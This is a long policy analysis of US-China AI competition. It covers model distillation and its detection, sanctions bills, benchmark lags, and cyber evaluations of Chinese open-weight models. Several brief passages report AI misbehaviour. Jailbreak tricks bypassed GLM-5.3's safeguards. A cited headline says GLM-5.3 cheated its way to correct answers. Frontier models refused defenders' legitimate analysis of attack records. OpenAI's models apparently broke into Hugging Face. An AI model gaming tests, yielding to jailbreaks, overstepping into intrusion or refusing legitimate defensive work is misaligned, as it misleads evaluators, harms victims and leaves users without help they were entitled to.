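Detection errors burden honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95 per cent of distillers while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It will flag 95 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers. If the provider asks those customers for more information, the errors merely annoy them.

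The September advisory's harsher recommendation was to subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. Providers could limit the depth of reasoning or send suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). With the detector above, more than ten honest customers would get worse answers without knowing it for every distiller. Providers should reserve this response for accounts where they have much stronger evidence than a pattern of requests.

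Most leading providers already hide some of their models' output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full text is especially useful for training a student model. Javaheri and colleagues found that earlier tests overstated how well summaries and deliberately altered answers protect a model, because the tests left out the reinforcement learning that a serious copier would do after training on the outputs.

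Hiding more of a model's output would hurt its intended users. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, as Javaheri and colleagues point out, and so does someone collecting proofs as training data. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the whole field of distillation defences as at an early stage.

A provider can also put a faint statistical pattern, called a watermark, into its model's text. If a student model later reproduced the pattern, the provider would have evidence that the answers had reached the student's training data, which it can't get by monitoring accounts. That evidence might not prove a deliberate campaign, because people post AI answers all over the internet and a developer that collects web pages will pick some of them up.

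### Sharing data among companies

A distiller that spreads its requests among several providers may not look suspicious to any of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about such cases in early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. By pooling records, companies can link accounts on different services to the same group, and their attribution is more credible than one made by a single company.

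AI companies' lawyers have kept the exchange narrow, since competitors that share information about customers risk breaking antitrust law. According to Just Security, limited sharing for security would probably be legal, and the government should say so, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014. Members of both parties have introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act to allow more sharing, according to Rep. George Whitesides' office (*Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). More sharing would spread customers' details to companies they never dealt with, and a mistaken match could lock someone out of every leading model at once.

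### Sanctions and pending bills

The main proposal for punishing distillers is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the attackers with fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list of attackers. Officials would vote on adding companies to the Entity List, and the President could, but wouldn't have to, freeze their U.S. assets.

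The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. It was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. In December, Eastland reported three China measures in the annual defence package, which concern chips and chipmaking equipment.

As introduced, the bill defines an attack broadly. It covers any buyer who extracts one model's abilities to improve another and, in doing so, evades an access control, uses false credentials or simply breaks terms of service that forbid training on the answers. Officials may infer the buyer's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests. Although the bill is aimed at China and Russia, its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. Under this definition,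 a French start-up that trained a small model on Claude's answers could be put on the same list as DeepSeek.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants Congress to limit it to account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between providers and change often, so a developer could widen the reach of federal sanctions by editing its own terms. She also wants explicit protection for academic research and security testing, and a public summary of the evidence behind each listing, because much of that evidence would come from the accused company's competitors.

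The Entity List restricts items rather than services, so listing a company would not directly close its API account. It would make it harder for the company to buy chips and other American products. That matters more to Alibaba, which has large orders from Nvidia, than to a developer that relies on Huawei. American cloud providers would have to screen their customers for links to the listed companies. Freezing assets would go further and could disrupt American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Users of these models had already lobbied against broad restrictions in July.

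Congress has not yet defined a distillation attack. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill from 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define the term with industry and then publish voluntary standards for preventing such attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Doing that before imposing sanctions would be sensible.

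### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and each side had an obvious reason to favor its own explanation.

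The most useful measurements come from Epoch AI, though it calls the evidence patchy. On one mathematics test, models distilled from R1 did as well as ordinary models that had used roughly hundreds of times more computing power in their initial training. On difficult science questions, they matched models that had used only several times more. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that across a broad range of abilities distillation increases a developer's effective computing power several times, but not tenfold. If the true figure were three, a Chinese developer with a tenth of an American rival's computing power could perform as though it had three tenths, a large gain that would still leave most of the gap.

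Reinforcement learning limits the gain from distillation, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems and found that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and that combining the two worked best. Lambert believes that, for this reason, distillation matters less than it used to, and that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. He still expects distillation to help when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead.

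Chinese developers could also replace the outputs of American models, though at greater expense. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) points out that American developers pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that China has plenty of experts too. Beren's company, Zyphra, trains on other models' output because it is much cheaper, so he is hardly a neutral judge of the practice. But DeepSeek supplied good evidence for his view when it trained an early version of R1's reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. This worked, though the result was less efficient and a little odd.

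A model can surpass the one it was distilled from if its developer adds good data and training of its own. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was better than the larger Claude Opus, whose outputs he thinks had helped train it. Treasury Secretary Bessent's stronger conclusion in September, that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," therefore doesn't follow.

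Preventing Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs would probably hurt some more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would be worse for independent companies such as Moonshot than for large technology groups with their own data. The delay to Z.ai's flagship model may be an early example, since one of Reuters' sources partly blamed it on American defences against distillation.

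## Judging a restriction against the models China already has

Chinese developers now sell good models of their own, however much distillation helped them, and a buyer who loses access to an American model can switch to one. The parcel company in Shenzhen would lose almost nothing if every American provider closed its account, because any leading Chinese model can tell a customer where a parcel is. A hacking team trying to break into a foreign power company might lose a great deal if it could no longer use American models.

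To measure the loss, an analyst has to choose a buyer and a task, find the best model that buyer could use instead, and test both models on the task with the same budget. The comparison shows how much less often the substitute succeeds and how long the buyer must wait for a substitute that succeeds as often. People usually mean this wait when they say China is a certain number of months behind.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

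CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, treats models like students sitting the same exam. It estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, choosing the values that best fit the results if:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then looks for the date when the best American models had the same ability. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind and performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because it chose its tests before it saw any results and used two that weren't public.

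On CAISI's published scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were better by a factor of:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

Easy tests make the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 look small. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. But if V4 Pro solves it 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than three percentage points.

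Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber abilities, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's tests used 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks on whole networks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with closed models on an Epoch AI index.

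| Chinese model | Evaluator and subject | American equivalent | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
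| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 |

CAISI named equivalents for GLM-5.2 without stating a lag, so those two rows simply count the months between release dates.

These results are close to the longer record. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Sources agree less about the trend. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro showed the gap widening, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda. The choice of tests could also explain the difference. AISI, which has no obvious reason to flatter Chinese models, found them catching up on cyber tasks.

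All these lags are measured between public releases. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that this understates how far behind Chinese developers are, because Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If an American developer waited three months to release a model and its Chinese equivalent waited a few days, a six-month lag between releases would mean the Chinese model was finished nearly nine months after the American one. Release dates are still the right measure for customers, who can't buy an unreleased model, but the longer figure is the better measure of whether chip controls have slowed Chinese training.

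### Why a small average can hide a large gap

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at only 3 per cent, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of tests, and Anthropic's model 83.4. A month later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on a different index, a gap of 28 per cent. (The nine-month lag that the same article warns of is a projection.)

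Neither figure is much help to an official worried about one particular ability. CAISI's results for V4 Pro, averaged within each subject, show why:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98 | 96 | 2 |
| Natural sciences | 87.5 | 82 | 5.5 |
| Software engineering | 79.5 | 59 | 20.5 |
| Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| Cyber | 71 | 32 | 39 |

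The average gap is 20 points, but testing only mathematics and science would have shown a gap of about four. The cyber gap, which matters most to national security, is nearly twice the average. It is also the least certain of the five, because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

A lag in months can mislead in the same way. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on cyber, less than its overall lag. But on a test of building attacks, it scored 21 per cent, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. Between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, American developers made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jumps.

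Anyone who wants a larger American lead should therefore be able to say which ability it should be in and how large it should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that fear of losing a race shapes the debate more than any benchmark does. Without a target, no measured gap could show that a restriction had succeeded.

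### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. In between, the British and American institutes released their first results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

The institutes used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a flaw and must build an attack that uses it, with credit for each stage it reaches. At the most serious stage, the attacker can run any code. The second test is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes think a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

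| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of ten attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The American ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

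Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model had the same independent chance of success at each of the 32 steps, it would finish about 65 per cent of its attacks with a 98.7 per cent chance per step, but only 10 per cent with a 93.1 per cent chance. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows how two models can look alike on short exercises and perform very differently in a whole operation.

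These success rates are imprecise because the samples are small. One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. No successes in 41 is compatible with a rate of up to 7 per cent, if the flaws were equally hard. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the attacker was not penalised for setting off alarms.

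The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A hacker who can't get past an American provider's filters might therefore do better with K3, even though it is the weaker model. Losing an American account would set that hacker back less than the table suggests, though it would be a bigger loss for a hacker with a reliable jailbreak.

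An attacker who can keep trying also needs only one success. At a success rate of 10 per cent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a run on its network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000, though in a real company the failures might alert someone.

### GLM-5.3 and the end of a head start

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that freely available models had caught up so far that there was little left to gain by withholding Mythos. The K3 results a month later suggest that this argument was premature, though it did not remain so for long.

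On 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Z.ai's new model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview had in April. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers reached similar conclusions about the model's ability. Irregular, which tests models for security risks, gave it 13 attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

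Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws planted in open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, the model drew on code it had memorised, presumably during training, so it may do worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen.

Attackers don't always need the best model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could identify browser flaws from their published fixes and build working attacks before users had received the update. This took about $1,000 of computing power. Once an open-weight model can carry out an attack like this, keeping a better model from the attacker does little to prevent it.

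Mythos Preview's restricted release did give the selected defenders an ability that no published model matched between April and August. Fasano and colleagues credit them with finding more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix.

### Who has to wait for a substitute

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyzes this trade-off mathematically, asking what a developer should do with a finished model that could help both attackers and defenders. The developer could keep the weights and control access, give defenders a head start before publishing, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any.

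The analysis separates three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal a model, distil it or build their own. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is free. Defenders include many small organisations with no special access. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. While a group waits, its chance of getting one in the next month stays constant. The rate λ sets that chance, and the average wait is 1/λ.

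The main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the ability than defenders exactly when their λ is higher. Publishing immediately would raise a group's expected ability at a later time *t* by:

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both, publication raises the adversaries' expected ability one year later by 0.39*q* and the defenders' by 0.50*q*. The adversaries gain less because they would probably have found a substitute by then anyway.

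This doesn't mean that developers should publish, because opportunistic attackers would gain almost the whole of *q*, since few of them could have found another route, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey adds these drawbacks to the calculation and compares the four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards comes out best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and nearly unrestricted weights in 7 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, controlled access comes out best in 32 per cent of combinations, and with narrower ones in 8 per cent.

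The formula for a head start is more useful in practice. If defenders put protection in place at rate μ and the developer publishes after a time τ, the chance that a defender is ready before both the adversary and the public have the model is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's μ of 2.5 means that defenders take nearly five months on average to install a fix. At that rate, a one-year head start works 70 per cent of the time. It works 55 per cent of the time if adversaries wait only six months on average, which is closer to the measured lags. In that case, extending the head start indefinitely would add only about one percentage point, so defenders would gain far more from installing fixes faster.

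The model's inputs are its weakest part. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, starting with how long sophisticated adversaries actually wait. The lag between release dates is only a rough guide, since a spy agency might steal the weights sooner and a small hospital might need another year to use a model it had downloaded. The model also counts a substitute as either adequate or not, although a substitute can be partly adequate, as Kimi K3 was when it could get halfway through a network attack.

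The argument that withholding favours adversaries also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. Today both often wait for a Chinese developer to publish its next model, and both get it on the same day. If that were the only route, neither group would be ahead and the argument would fail. Adversaries keep an advantage only through routes that defenders lack, such as theft.

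In one real case, defenders relied on a Chinese model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models behind commercial APIs, whose providers the company did not name. The models refused because the attack records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a restriction can hinder the people it is supposed to protect.

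### A Chinese reference line for American releases

By late July 2026, Chinese advances had left the United States needing to choose a direction for its AI policy, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* One reported proposal would use the leading Chinese open models as a reference point for deciding which weights American developers may publish. Developers would be unwise to plan around this proposal, because the sourcing is thin and *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, the analysis of US policy cited earlier, calls it a rumour in its title.

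If anyone can already download Kimi K3, an American model that is no better gives China nothing new. The AI Diffusion Rule raised its threshold for closed weights on the same principle, although it compared models by the number of operations used to train them.

The government would have to compare each dangerous ability separately rather than base the line on average scores, because an American model could match K3 on average and still be far better at building attacks. It would also have to consider how easily people could run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3, while OpenAI's larger open-weight model of 2025 runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A new model that had K3's abilities but ran on so little hardware would let many more people use those abilities, even if its test scores were no higher.

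The line would also move whenever a Chinese developer published a better model, so Moonshot or Z.ai would in effect decide what American companies could release. American developers could at best match their Chinese competitors, which would be a problem for anyone who wants the world to build on American models.

An outright ban on open weights would go much further, and an industry letter has opposed one. Companies that publish open models or build on them have money at stake, but the Hugging Face case supports part of their argument. AISI, which has no commercial stake, also lists benefits of open models, including that users can keep their data private and adapt the model, and that no provider can withdraw it. It also says that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a permanent risk. A ban limited to American developers would give up the benefits of American open models and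 leave most of that risk in place, because Chinese developers would keep publishing theirs.

### Limits on Chinese models in the United States

US policymakers have also considered keeping Chinese models out. The mildest restrictions cover only government use. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and other states followed. That June, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop most federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversary countries. In January, Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a much broader ban on importing any Chinese AI technology.

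Blocking a Chinese company's app or API would be fairly easy, because the company controls the service and American networks and app stores can stop carrying it. Weights that Americans have already downloaded would be harder to restrict. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. An import ban would make future downloads illegal, but it wouldn't clearly apply to copies already in the United States.

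The government could forbid people to use the copies of a model they already have. When the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, it stopped sales and updates but didn't penalise customers who kept the program. That worked fairly well because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a model's weights keep working indefinitely without them.

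Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The American coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, as The Decoder reports, and Thinking Machines trained partly on the output of Kimi, a Chinese model. A broad definition would cover both companies' models, but under a narrow one anyone could avoid the ban by training a Chinese model a little further.

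A ban that relied on the President's emergency economic powers might fail in court as well. The law that grants those powers protects the import of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that protection when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Nobody has tested whether it covers model weights. A new statute would avoid this problem but could still be challenged under the First Amendment.

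A foreign user, such as a British bank, might choose a Chinese open-weight model so that Washington can't switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that this protection is more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. American pressure could make an American cloud company refuse to run the model, even though the bank would still have its copy.

### Beijing's plans to limit foreign access

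Beijing has reportedly made its own plans to limit foreign access to China's best models. This would be an abrupt change. Commey notes that China's 2025 plan for global AI governance called for cross-border open-source communities, and that a statement from its main AI conference endorsed them again in July 2026.

China already has a list of technologies that companies need permission to export, and it could add model weights to that list. Beijing added recommendation algorithms in August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. It could also simply tell a handful of companies to stop publishing weights.

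Neither step would affect weights already released. Copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are on servers worldwide, and China's rules give it no power to recall them. Beijing could have foreigners' API accounts closed immediately. It could also stop a release that a developer had announced but not completed, as it could have done during the eleven days before Moonshot published K3's weights.

The effect would grow with time. A published model that is seven months behind the American frontier today will be 19 months behind in a year if nobody publishes a better one. Attackers and defenders outside China who depend on free models would also fall behind.

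If the newest Chinese models were closed to foreigners, Chinese customers could still use them, so an American restriction on tokens would deny the parcel company no more than it does now. But Washington would find it harder to tell how much the restriction denied. The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests on K3 in July because of how it was hosted, and they could measure even less of a model closed to foreigners.

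## Choosing a combination of restrictions

A Chinese company that loses one route to advanced AI usually looks for another, so the effect of a restriction depends on what else is restricted. A developer can train a model on either bought or rented chips, so blocking one achieves little while the other stays available. But using a model requires both weights and chips, so blocking either one may be enough.

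### How one restriction changes another

Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, welcomed the remote access rule in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* but warned that closing some loopholes makes others more important. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. In October, ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* roughly estimated that China had the equivalent of about a million H100s in chips of its own design and could rent almost another million in Southeast Asia, while the United States had more than 30 million. If both estimates are right, China could use about 2.5 million in total, and American chips inside China made up the remaining half million.

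If the rule ended all renting, smuggling in 100,000 H100s would add about 7 per cent to China's computing power, rather than 4 per cent, and smugglers could presumably charge more for them. McGuire expects smugglers to move from Malaysia to countries that need no licence, and Chinese companies to rent in Northern Virginia, where the rule doesn't apply. American officials could at least inspect those sites without asking a foreign government.

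A shortage of chips also makes distillation more attractive. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that training on a stronger model's answers increases a developer's effective computing power severalfold, which matters most to a developer that can't get more chips. Leicht notes in *Cut Off* that this kind of distillation needs more or less unrestricted API access. Unrestricted token sales therefore offset some of the effect of chip restrictions, but not all of it, because the reinforcement learning that follows distillation still takes a lot of chips.

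Stolen or open weights are less useful to someone who has few chips to run them on, but how much less depends on the purpose. Any intelligence agency can find the 64 chips that Kimi K3 needs, but a public service with 100 million users, each using 20,000 tokens a day, would need about 46,000 chips at the illustrative rate used earlier. David Feith of the Hudson Institute says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as China's best, so a Chinese provider using domestic chips would need far more. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, argues that computing power decides the contest once models are close to parity. She overstates how close they are, since K3 did much worse than American models on cyber tests, but chips do matter more as good weights become free.

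Cutting off tokens sends customers to Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers send requests to many models, so the figure excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The share had also been rising well before the June directive, and low prices probably explain much of the increase. Still, when a customer switches, the American provider loses revenue and the Chinese provider gains revenue and feedback from a new user.

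When US companies sell tokens to China, they give their Chinese rivals training data, but refusing to sell sends customers to those rivals. Any combination of restrictions will have at least one of these effects to some degree.

### Restricting chips but selling tokens

Under this package, Chinese companies couldn't buy advanced chips or rent large clusters, but ordinary businesses could use American models through an API. Few people argue for exactly this. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) comes close, since it proposes that the United States keep the chips and sell only access to them. AI Frontiers favoured renting from American data centres for similar reasons. The argument is even stronger for tokens than for rented chips, because a company that rents a cluster can train a new model and keep the weights, while a token customer gets only a model's answers.

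Selling tokens could also bring in more money than selling chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on the mainland in late 2025, or $37,500 a chip. In the earlier illustration, one chip produced 63 billion tokens in four years. The price at which the tokens would bring in as much as the chip is:

$37,500 ÷ 63,000 million tokens ≈ $0.60 per million tokens

Leading American models cost many times that, though the provider also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff. The money would go to different companies, which helps explain why Nvidia hasn't taken up the idea.

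China's government has drawn a similar line for its own exports. In October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft that would require licences for transferring advanced AI technology, including model weights, but not for selling access through API. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* explains the difference by leverage, because API users stay dependent on a Chinese provider and the holder of a file does not. (Models already released with open weights and widely adopted would get automatic approval.)

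The obvious objection to selling tokens to China is distillation, which is part of why OpenAI and Anthropic have refused Chinese customers. Providers could limit how much each customer buys and look more closely at accounts that collect reasoning or code. These measures would work better for a hospital than for a software company whose ordinary questions look like training data. Leicht also objects that serving tokens uses scarce chips, so every Chinese customer competes with an American one. But a chip sold to China is also unavailable to Americans, and its maker can't reassign it when demand rises in the US.

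Beijing might not let the trade grow large. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that a public AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. An American model would probably not pass, so the parcel company might have to use the American model only for internal work and a Chinese model for its customers.

### Selling chips but withholding the best models

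American policy resembled this package for part of 2026. The administration licensed H200s for China and, in June, cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) makes the usual case for the chip sales, that they take money from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research and keep Chinese AI firms dependent. It opposes the 25 per cent charge on those sales because the charge would work against all three aims. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) cites Jensen Huang's estimate that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year.

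McGuire thought the combination was backwards. Four days after the June directive, he told Schneider that it was "insane" for Canadians to lose access to American models while the chips used to make them were "free to be sent to China" through loopholes. He exaggerated a little, since BIS had just reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences, and hardly any licensed H200s had arrived. But Chinese companies could still rent as many chips as they liked in Malaysia for another five months. His main point is hard to rebut. A chip can help to train every model its owner builds for years, so a government that sells chips to China in order to protect a lead in models is helping China to close that lead. The chips also make any weights that a Chinese company steals or downloads more useful.

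AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would cap the number of chips it sells to China and tie their quality to that of Chinese alternatives. The H200 would probably fail the quality test, since it has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. The cap matters more, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more.

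The dependence that ITIF hopes for may no longer be possible. Brookings' *Ball game’s over* argues that China's authorities no longer consider American chip companies reliable and wouldn't let Chinese firms depend on them even if the firms wanted to. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* adds that Beijing is pursuing self-sufficiency while its companies use American chips to keep up, so selling to them supports both efforts. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong are good evidence for Brookings' argument. If Beijing won't let the chips in, this package earns little money and creates little dependence.

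### Restricting every route

In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls for tighter controls on computing power and for action to disrupt distillation. Together with Anthropic's own ban on Chinese-owned customers, these measures would restrict chips, rented computing power and tokens at once. Anthropic would benefit commercially because the policy would hold back its Chinese competitors.

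McGuire's better argument for a large lead is that it gives the United States time to regulate AI at home. The Biden administration spent a year discussing the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt only with the international part of the problem. A government whose rivals are months behind has to regulate in a hurry, and McGuire thinks this will lead to more episodes like the June directive.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical but suggests a similar package. It expects people to get round any single control, and says that better algorithms have already weakened chip controls. It proposes three layers: thresholds on the computing power available for training, limits on what people can ask a model and how often, and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud. It argues that getting past all three is much harder than getting past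 one or two.

How well restrictions on chips, model weights and tokens work together depends on whether a buyer needs to get past all three or only one. Suppose each restriction stops half of all attempts, independently of the others. A buyer who needs to get past all three succeeds one time in eight, while a buyer who can use any open route succeeds seven times in eight, because that buyer fails only if all three are blocked. Combining restrictions would therefore be most effective against a laboratory that needs both a large cluster and a steady supply of answers from American models, and much less effective against a company that just wants a good chatbot.

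Graylin and Rosenwasser reject denial altogether. In their view, three years of chip controls pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away, and the gap with the US narrowed. They add that export controls do not affect the areas where China leads, such as rare earths, batteries, power generation and robots. They would keep American models open to the world, regulate them at home and cooperate with China where both sides have something to lose.

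Their evidence on the gap is weaker than they suggest. The average lag since 2023 has been about seven months, but nobody knows how large it would have been without controls. They also treat Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s as a sign that it isn't racing to build the most capable AI, when it could equally be protecting its chip industry for a longer race. They are more convincing on the drawbacks of denying models to everyone abroad. American Action Forum takes a middle view based on the Cold War, when coordinated controls by the United States and its allies delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but did not cut it off.

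Restricting every route also requires the most cooperation from other governments. If Malaysia checks cloud customers and its neighbour doesn't, the customers will move there. Chatham House acknowledges this and points out that US policy has changed too often for allies to plan around it.

### Restricting only named dangerous abilities and users

The narrowest combination would not restrict ordinary trade. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* accepts restrictions on abilities with clear military uses and on adversary governments, but argues that American models should otherwise spread as widely as possible. The article compares AI to operating systems and cloud computing, where American companies gained influence because foreigners built on their products. More users also provide data and feedback that help developers improve their models.

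A package like this gives the United States something to trade. In April 2026, after Anthropic limited its Mythos preview to selected organisations, China Books Review's *Before parity* proposed using the model to test the software of important Chinese firms on a negotiated list. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and each firm would have a token cap. In return, China would show restraint in cyberspace and promise to give others time to repair their defences if a Chinese model ever moved ahead. Under the proposal, Washington would extend cooperation only as China's conduct measurably improved.

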